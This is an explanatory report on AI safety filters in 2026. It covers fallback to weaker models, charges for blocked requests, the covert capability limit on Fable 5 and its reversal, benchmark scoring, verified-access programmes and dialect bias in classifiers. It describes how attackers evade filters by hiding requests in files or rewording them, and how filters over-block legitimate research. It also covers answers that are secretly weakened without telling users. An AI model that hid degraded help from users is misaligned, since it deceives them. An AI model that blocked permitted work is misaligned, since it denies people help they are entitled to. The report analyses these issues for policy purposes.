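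One flag can therefore affect many harmless messages. Suppose the filter flags the fifth message in a conversation of 25, and the user never switches back. The weaker model then answers 84% of the messages, although the filter flagged only 4%. A count of flagged messages therefore understates how many the weaker model answers.

If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a request is flagged, and the user can either edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather reword a question than have another model take over halfway through a project.

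By default, Anthropic's API returns a refusal when a request is flagged. The refusal arrives as a normal response with no answer in it, so a developer who hasn't planned for this may show customers a blank reply. Developers can opt in to fallback, which sends the request to a weaker model, using either Anthropic's recommended model or up to three they choose themselves. If the weaker model has reached its usage limit, the customer still gets the refusal.

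After a fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids paying for an attempt that the filter would probably block again. These answers don't contain the usual handover marker, because no model declined a request on that turn. A developer who wants to tell customers which model they are using has to check the model's name each time.

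The filter can also trigger partway through an answer. If the developer is streaming the text to the customer as the model writes it, the weaker model continues from where the stronger one stopped, so a single answer can contain text from both. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the weaker model starts the answer over.

Only a classifier block triggers these retries. When the main model declines a request, its refusal can arrive as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's documentation on streaming refusals. The software then treats the refusal as a finished answer and doesn't try another model.

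### Who pays for a blocked request

In June 2026 Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its filter blocked before the model had written anything. By September it charged for such blocks in biology, frontier AI development and the extraction of reasoning, but blocks in cybersecurity and other areas remained free. If the filter stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the input and the text already written, whatever the subject. If a weaker model answers instead, the customer also pays that model's price, minus a credit for part of the cost of sending it the conversation.

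Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its filters. Without the charge, an attacker could test thousands of phrasings for free. But the charge depends on the length of the text, so it is small for short test questions. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked questions of 100 tokens each would cost $10. A single blocked request with a 200,000-token set of lab documents would cost $2, plus the price of the fallback answer. The charge may discourage casual probing, but it would be negligible for a well-funded group.

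Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. But its policy may not count blocks on legitimate dual-use research as false positives, so the low number doesn't mean that virologists are rarely blocked.

### Blocks caused by text the user didn't type

Anthropic's checks cover files, memory, search results and connected services such as email. Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to list the deadlines in this week's email, and one message is a security newsletter with sample attack code. The software adds the newsletter to the text that the model and the classifier read, so the classifier may flag the whole request even though the person asked only about dates.

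The flagged passage can keep triggering flags for as long as it stays in the conversation. If it is in stored memory, it could presumably reappear in a new conversation. Rewording the question wouldn't help in either case, because the passage caused the flag.

A developer's hidden instructions can have the same effect. Many products ask the model to fill in a fixed form, and some of these forms have a field called "reasoning". Anthropic warns that such a field can look like an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. The wording may also be in the description of a tool that the model can use. Customers could then find ordinary questions blocked and be unable to see the instruction responsible. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt.

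If the filter read only what the user typed, an attacker could evade it by putting a dangerous request in a file and typing "follow the instructions in the attachment". The filter also has to check any code the request refers to, since a request to "finish this function" is harmless or dangerous depending on the function.

Developers could make these blocks less confusing by pointing out the passage that caused them. The sample explanation in Anthropic's API documentation mentions possible "cyber harm" but doesn't identify a passage. More detail would help an honest user remove the newsletter, but it would also help an attacker work out which words to change.

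### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Astra model, announced in September 2026, has checks for misuse by users and for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these checks can slow, pause or stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may get a request to review the flagged action. Through the API, the task stops.

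Asking the user to approve an action makes sense when the model may have exceeded its instructions, because the user knows whether deleting a folder or contacting a server was part of the job. It does little against misuse, since a criminal can simply approve the action. OpenAI presumably relies on other measures against misuse.

The checks also catch work that has nothing to do with security, including long agent tasks already under way. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI acknowledged that the checks caused more friction at launch than it wanted. A pause can be worse during an agent's task than during a chat. If an agent stops in the first hour of an overnight job, the user may not find out until morning.

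OpenAI says in its API documentation for specialised cybersecurity models that it may also temporarily limit an account's access to the model while it reviews suspicious activity. It expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic, but acknowledges that it will sometimes flag legitimate defensive work. A security team could therefore lose access while responding to an attack, when a delay would do the most harm.

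The evidence about Google is more indirect. In the July round of the BioTIER test, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the service around the model. The testers got a block rather than an answer from a weaker Gemini model. These results don't show what people see in the Gemini app, or whether Google limits accounts after repeated flags.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The safeguard that secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers at launch targeted work on frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic described it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as these:

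- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations towards a certain behaviour
- applying a small amount of extra training that alters how the model responds

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. News reports sometimes confused the method with an ordinary fallback. For example, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a silent switch to a less capable model, but the system card had ruled out any change of model.

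Weakening a model while it runs is technically difficult. In the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls "apparent distress" in the model. The released version did not increase Anthropic's measures of distress.

Anthropic was mainly concerned that other developers might use Fable 5 to build equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore them. It also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their own AI chips.

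Critics quickly objected, some of them mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argued in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters in biology and cybersecurity, but asked why it hadn't used one here. He also said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and warned that it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

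Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. He thought this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about researchers who develop AI for diseases such as cancer.

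Anthropic gave in to the first group the day after launch, announcing that requests caught by this filter would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. It had revised the system card by 11 June. The restriction stayed, so the change did not address Howard's objection. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction entirely.

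Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" between visible and hidden safeguards. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly and expect very few false positives.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose a rival lab wants help with its training software. If the filter is visible, the lab can see within seconds whether a request was blocked and keep rewording it until it gets through. To counter this, Anthropic has to block a wider range of requests, many of them harmless. If the filter is hidden, the lab has to work out whether an answer is worse than it should be, perhaps by running an expensive training job. Anthropic can then target far fewer requests, without affecting most other researchers.

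But this calculation counts only the requests that the filter affects, and secrecy also harms everyone else. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training code can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic interfered. Many more than 0.03% of requests could raise that doubt. A wrongly targeted user can't report the mistake, so it is hard to check whether false positives are rare. And someone may build on bad code without knowing there was any reason to test it more carefully.

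With a visible fallback, even a wrongly flagged user gets a good answer and knows which model gave it. That seems better than secretly weakening answers, even if the visible filter flags several times as many requests. The case for secrecy would be stronger if a single leak could do irreversible damage, but Anthropic was uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development was.

The visible filter's false positives seem to have been less of a problem than Anthropic feared. In June, Anthropic warned that there would be more of them while it refined the filter. By September, it listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. But it has published no rates for the two versions, so the visible filter may still catch more harmless requests than the hidden one did. Opus 5.5 now has a similar filter.

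### What benchmark scores measure

When Fable 5 passes a test question to Opus 4.8, the benchmark measures a mix of both models. Testers can score such questions in several ways, and their choice can greatly change a model's rank.

Anthropic reported results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, the filter fired and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Over 445 trials, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

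If those trials had gone as well as Opus 4.8's average, Fable 5 would have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%.

The real score was 2.6 points lower. Changing models halfway through a task may hurt performance, or the flagged tasks may have been harder than average. With this many trials, the gap could also be due to chance.

The effect is tiny on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic software repairs, where Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. At the other extreme, ProgramBench tasks involve reproducing the behaviour of a compiled program, which the cybersecurity filter blocks, and Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for that test.

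Independent testers had a harder time, because they had no access to Mythos 5 for comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how they scored fallback answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis included them in its general index, where it received them on roughly 8% of the tasks. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with fallback answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure. The choice hardly mattered on its overall index, where Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback answers and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures.

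On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers were counted as its own, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when they weren't. Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, also separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that involved a fallback. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, while GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Fable 5's pass rate fell to 17.6% on tasks that involved a fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch in its logs and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to make this comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have exposed the foundation's secret questions.

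Testers can also mistake the effect of a filter for a model's lack of skill. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes software for running tests like these. By default, a refused task typically scores zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as indistinguishable from a real failure. Testers can instead set the software to stop with an error or record which model answered. Neither setting would have detected hidden weakening, because it left no refusal or change of model to record.

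Testers can also leave refused questions out of the score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. It scores 45 / 60 = 75% if the tester leaves out the refusals, and 45% if the tester counts them as failures. Neither score necessarily matches the model's true ability. The 75% would be too high if the filter blocked the hardest questions.

SecureBio uses this method for its biology knowledge tests. With its biology classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on questions about practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio notes that such scores measure performance on the questions the model answered, not the help available to users under normal safeguards.

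Some tests avoid the problem by removing the safeguards. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute ran the tests with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The results are alarming evidence of what the models can do, but an ordinary ChatGPT user can't expect the same help.

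| How the tester treats safeguards | Example | Capability the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Turns them off | UK AI Security Institute's December cyber tests | The underlying model's, which someone might reach through trusted access, a thorough jailbreak or stolen weights |
| Leaves out refused questions | SecureBio's virology score | The model's accuracy on the questions it answered |
| Counts refusals as failures | Fable 5's 55.56% on GPQA Diamond | What the public can get from the stronger model alone |
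| Includes fallback answers | Fable 5's 93.18% on GPQA Diamond | What a user gets from both models together |

A government that wants to know how much damage a stolen model could do needs a score from a test run with the safeguards off. A hospital choosing a model for its researchers should look at scores that include fallback answers, preferably on questions like its own. The hospital also needs to know when the test took place. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August without releasing a new model, so a score from June may be out of date.

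## Which subjects are blocked most and who can get exemptions

Fable 5's filters hardly changed its score on software repairs, but they lowered its score on graduate-level science questions by 38 points when testers counted refusals as failures. Most wrong blocks are in biology, chemistry and computer security. Developers set low blocking thresholds in these subjects because missing a dangerous request could do enormous harm. Legitimate work in them often reads exactly like preparation for an attack, so the filters block it too. A locksmith's questions also read like a burglar's, but a developer can accept the risk of answering them because a burglary does far less damage than an epidemic.

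### Why the text often isn't enough

To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. A question about making a virus multiply faster in a flask could come from a vaccine factory or from someone who wants a stock of the virus. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from snake venom. If a classifier had been run on the early laboratory notes, its input would have been a record of people purifying a poison. Their purpose became obvious years later, with the work of turning the discovery into a tablet.

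Gene therapy has the same problem. Doctors often use a harmless virus, the adeno-associated virus, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Many patients have been exposed to this virus before, so their immune systems may destroy the treatment. Researchers therefore want versions that evade existing immunity, a trait someone would also want in a virus meant as a weapon. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives an AI model that designs such versions as an example of medium risk. The paper rates the model medium rather than higher because it probably wouldn't work for other viruses.

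In computer security, defensive and malicious work can be identical, because a tester has to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real. Escape, a company that sells security testing, gives the example of asking a model to find a broken authorization check and prove that someone could exploit it. Such a flaw might let a customer see a stranger's bills by changing a number in a web address.

The tester's work is legitimate if the website's owner has given permission, but the request can't prove that. Anyone can type "I have permission", so the claim is weak evidence. A professional tone is weak evidence too. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

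Better training can stop a classifier from blocking a question about giraffes and natural selection. But when a virologist makes a request that would be dangerous from someone else, the developer needs to know more about the virologist.

### What professionals lost and got back

The best measurements come from tests with a known set of questions. In the anonymous exam test, Fable 5's early filters blocked every high-school biology question but no computer security questions. The cybersecurity filter did fire consistently on practical hacking tasks. The biology filter seems to have reacted to the subject, and the cybersecurity filter to attempts at hacking. A student could probably use Fable 5 to revise for a computer security exam but not a biology one.

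Users' reports are consistent with this. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, various users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards, and some of their sessions stopped in the middle of a task. People write about being blocked much more often than about getting a normal answer, so these complaints are good evidence that the problem exists but don't show how common it is.

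On launch day, Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and might route some legitimate security work away from Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reports that an earlier Claude model blocked their work one morning and that Anthropic approved their application for looser filters the same afternoon. The quick approval is encouraging, but it is one person's experience, from a time when the programme had only one level of access.

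After the August rewrite of Fable 5's biology rules, patients, students and teachers could again ask about lab results, symptoms and basic biology. Anthropic also expected healthcare workers to get more help with clinical tasks. But virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

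The 85% drop in biology fallbacks is an average, so one group of users could have seen no improvement. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for professional researchers, and the new one caused 150. If researchers still had 100 fallbacks, everyone else's would have fallen by 94%, from 900 to 50.

Later that month Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. Its announcement, *Expanding support for scientists*, explains that researchers in biology and chemistry would for now be limited to Opus-class models. Physicists who took up the offer could also use Anthropic's best public model.

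When Anthropic's most capable model blocked life science research for customers, the company's own researchers didn't have this restriction. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results in protein design and analytical chemistry that the company got during that time by using Mythos and Opus models together. Anthropic presents the project as part of a larger effort to speed up drug development.

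How much a blocked scientist loses depends on the task. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a general test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scores 75.3%. The filters evidently interfered with few of those tasks. On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, 85.1%. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same test with its safeguards off. A protein designer without access to Mythos may therefore lose little by using a weaker model, as long as that model's filters don't block the work.

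### How an identity check changes the odds

Trusted access programmes try to supply information that a request lacks. Suppose a developer receives a million requests for a working exploit, and 1,000 of them come from criminals. Without more information, each request has a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If allowing a malicious request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being malicious, which means blocking all million.

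Now suppose the developer checks who is asking, and the check passes 90% of the honest requests and 1% of the criminal ones.

| Group | Honest requests | Criminal requests | Chance that a request is criminal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone, before the check | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed the check | 899,100 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Did not pass | 99,900 | 990 | 1% |

The verified group is now well below the cutoff, so the developer can answer nearly 900,000 honest requests it would otherwise have blocked, even though the classifier and the requests are the same as before.

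The result depends on how many criminals pass the check. If 10% of the criminal requests got through, the verified group's risk would be about 0.011%, slightly above the cutoff, and the developer should still block everyone. A check this weak is therefore nearly useless for the most dangerous requests.

The check also makes requests from people who don't pass ten times as likely to be malicious as the average request was before, because most honest people have left that group. In practice the increase would be smaller, since many honest users never apply. But a developer with a good verification programme still has more reason to be strict with everyone outside it, including honest people who can't produce the right documents.

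Verification can also deter misuse, because someone who has shown a passport and knows that the company keeps records has more to lose. The example leaves out this effect, and including it would make the case for checking identity somewhat stronger.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first gave defenders special access in April 2026 through *Project Glasswing*, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing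 to 200 organizations*.

A separate Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable models. On 6 October Anthropic relaunched the program with three tiers and added Mythos. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
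|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

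An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they do.

Applicants for Red Team Access must give evidence of their skill and authority as well as their identity. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a real security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. To prove its skill, it can supply evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.

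This nearly supplies the missing fact, but Anthropic still has to trust the team about individual tests, because a verified tester's request would look the same whether or not they had permission to attack the system.

Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they need to do that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need only defensive tools. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review.

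No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference or any request that states a malicious purpose. Approved users may still have legitimate requests blocked. The programme changes only the cybersecurity filters, so a team investigating an attack on a vaccine laboratory could still trigger the biology filter.

Participants must also let Anthropic keep their data, and by default its staff can review what its automated checks flag. Organisations already exempt from data storage for Anthropic's top models can keep that exemption when they use the programme internally.

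Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, who may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic now accepts applications for defensive products with similar restrictions, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

The waiting times are targets, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of applications or the share it approves. In an earlier edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, Anthropic promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days for every tier. By December, the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and Anthropic was missing the Red Team target because of high demand. Checking a passport evidently takes much less time than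 verifying that a team of professional hackers is what it claims to be.

Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait, and anyone turned down can apply again after seven days. These rules reduce the harm from a slow or mistaken decision, but they don't help a small testing firm much if it has a client waiting and needs the exploit tools that only Red Team Access allows.

### Access for life scientists

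Biologists had to wait longer for access than security teams. In late August 2026, more than four months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. The Life Sciences Verification Program was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. Researchers could apply by the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

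The programme gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that allow more biology. Anthropic describes the participants as vetted organisations. Anthropic's 30-day data storage rule still applies by default, but the company is developing a system that would run automated checks on data held in the customer's own storage. This might suit a drug company that doesn't want data about its unpublished molecules on another company's servers.

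One of OpenAI's two routes for life scientists is its Life Science Research Special Access Program, which offers a less restricted version of the company's ordinary services to select institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* explains that the company reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the system still blocks weapons-related content and OpenAI still monitors for abuse. Institutions must request an application through their account representative.

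The other route is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life science research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as GPT-5.5 with further training in biology. OpenAI limited it to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with beneficial projects and strong security. Anthropic instead gives vetted users the same model as the public, with looser filters. GPT-Rosalind users get a model with more biological skill as well as permission to use that skill, so a wrongly approved applicant could gain more than under Anthropic's approach.

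When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April, only qualified business customers in the US could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. On 11 September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide and promised them later models in the series as they came out, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). To use it through the API, an organisation must still pass an eligibility review and be approved. Under the name Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI also supports public health teams and trusted developers working on early detection, diagnostics and treatments, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind*.

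### OpenAI's access for security teams

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber broadly resembles Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. On 30 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's programme began, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. By June it was vetting researchers and organisations for access to a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which they could use to find bugs, study malware and learn how attacks worked.

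OpenAI has since built GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic lists at 61% on a cybersecurity benchmark where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The scores come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. OpenAI still monitors approved accounts and can limit them during a review.

### Who is left out

Carter and Butchello's framework is a useful standard for judging these programmes, although they wrote it for specialised biological tools, not general chatbots. In their framework, the strictness of the check depends on the tool's risk and the kind of access the user gets. They interviewed people who had managed access to such tools and to biological databases, then revised a draft after more interviews and a workshop.

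| Risk of the tool | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | An identifiable, legitimate user | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | An identifiable, legitimate user |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. With an API, the developer can monitor use and cut off access, so the framework allows easier checks for API access. Even simple monitoring can help, such as flagging an account that suddenly sends far more requests than usual.

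A developer following this framework would let a scientist use a high-risk tool through an API after three checks. It would confirm the scientist's identity, perhaps with a video call or an ID document. It would look for a link to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks, and accept a reasonable explanation if there were none. It would also ask the scientist to complete a short training course on misuse, if one existed. The scientist wouldn't need a grant or an existing contract with the developer.

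OpenAI's special access programme is narrower, because it considers only existing customers with service agreements. A contract may help OpenAI enforce its rules, but it isn't evidence that a laboratory is safe. This requirement could exclude a careful university group that has no agreement while admitting a richer one that does.

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced, established institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to decide because automated checks might miss unusual but honest cases. Another stressed the importance of free or low-cost access. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme isn't available on the company's free plan.

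Under Anthropic's rules, independent security researchers can get Defense Access, which covers malware analysis and confirming flaws. The target wait is two days. But they can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, so someone who writes exploits alone for a living would have to set up or join a firm to get it.

Small testing firms can qualify by a separate route. One recent credit in the firm's own name in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws, is enough. Without that or a recognised accreditation, the firm must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These rules seem reasonable for a tool that writes exploits, but they shut out a new two-person firm for its first year unless it finds and publishes a flaw.

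People in some countries may be unable to get an exemption. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that somebody could divert the model's capabilities, and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The concern about forced access is sensible, since even an honest company can't refuse a secret order from its government. But a hospital's security team could be refused because of where the hospital is. Anthropic doesn't list the countries affected, so the team might not know this before applying.

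The US government also has a large say in who gets access. It helps review applications for Specialized Access and has been working with Anthropic to set up the company's life sciences programme. A European bank that wants to test its payment network with the least restricted tier therefore needs approval through a process that involves a foreign government. Such access can also disappear quickly, as the export controls in June showed.

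### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Even an excellent identity check doesn't help if somebody else later logs in with the approved person's password.

Anthropic's programme therefore sets rules for the customer's own security. Defense Access requires customers to give a second proof of identity at login and, for now, to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that gives software access to the model, and anyone who copies the key gets the same access. If a key is replaced every seven days and a thief steals it at a random time without being noticed, it works for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting API keys and require a login method that resists phishing.

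The higher tiers also require background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Organisations attest to these measures, so Anthropic relies partly on their honesty. Some rules, though, are enforced automatically. A workspace in Anthropic's developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. If an organisation has more users than it is allowed, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

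These measures make theft harder but can't rule out a dishonest employee. Suppose 1 in 10,000 approved users turned out to be malicious or lost control of an account. If 1,000 organisations each filled 75 places, that would leave about seven or eight people able to write exploits with one of the best models in the world. So it makes sense to keep monitoring verified users, even if they find it intrusive.

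### Companies as gatekeepers

Security firms used to compete mainly through their staff, data and infrastructure. Now that AI models can find software flaws, firms also need access to models, and two AI companies decide who gets the best ones. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios.

Early access can give a company an advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the first Project Glasswing partners in April. A competitor outside the project had to wait until October to apply for a Mythos model through the Cyber Verification Program. In those six months, the early partners could find and fix flaws in their own products with a tool that the competitor couldn't buy.

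Anthropic had good reason to start with companies like these, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects all its users, including the competitor's customers. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which would otherwise have struggled to pay. Choosing which companies get access first is easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a permanent way to run a market.

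The companies also have business interests in the fields where they control access. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, but outside firms can't yet get approval for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic also used models in its drug development work while restricting how others could use them in biology. This doesn't show that Anthropic has treated a competitor unfairly, but a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the reason was safety or business.

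Published rules help with this problem. Carter and Butchello recommend criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied. Anthropic's list of accepted evidence for Red Team Access is specific enough for a firm to predict whether it will qualify. Its statements about legal environments and diversion risk are too vague for that, as is OpenAI's reference to "a range of governance and safety indicators". Approval figures by country and size of organisation would show much more about whether the programmes are fair.

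Organizations outside the companies could also make some of the decisions. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that check users for many biological tools, because small developers can't run such checks well by themselves. A scientist could then prove their identity to one platform instead of to every developer. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large joint security projects. Such a body would be at least as useful for deciding who gets access, as long as it didn't sell security software or develop drugs itself.

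## Error rates across dialects, languages and identities

Trusted access programmes loosen filters for people in certain jobs. Two people who make the same harmless request can also get different results because one writes in another dialect or language, or mentions being gay.

Most of the evidence concerns filters for hate speech and abusive language, which have to assess tone as well as content. Filters for weapons or hacking requests have a different task, so they may make different mistakes or affect different people.

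### How filters learn the wrong cues

In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues found that Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". This happened because identity terms were unusually common in the training comments that annotators had labelled toxic, according to the summary in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). Many of those comments used "gay" as an insult, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

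The labels can also be wrong, because the people who write them may not know the dialect. African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many African Americans speak. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary way to say "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that Perspective rated the AAE version 95% toxic and the other 6%.

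In two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000, tweets that looked more like African American English (AAE) were more likely to carry a label such as "offensive" or "abusive". A model estimated each tweet's dialect from its words.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set. The one trained on the smaller set marked 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, which is more typical of white users. Its overall accuracy was still higher for AAE (94.3% against 87.5%). Annotators had probably labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that marked nearly all of them offensive would usually match the annotators' labels.

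Misses, however, were more common among white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the larger set passed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

To find out how much of this came from the annotators, the researchers had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets. In 42.5% of the ratings of AAE tweets, workers given no extra information judged that the tweet could offend somebody. That share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white.

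Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern across five sets of labelled tweets. They trained a simple classifier on each set, then ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language resembled that of mostly black or mostly white neighbourhoods. One classifier marked 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets as offensive and 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. Nearly all the other comparisons also showed higher rates for black-aligned tweets.

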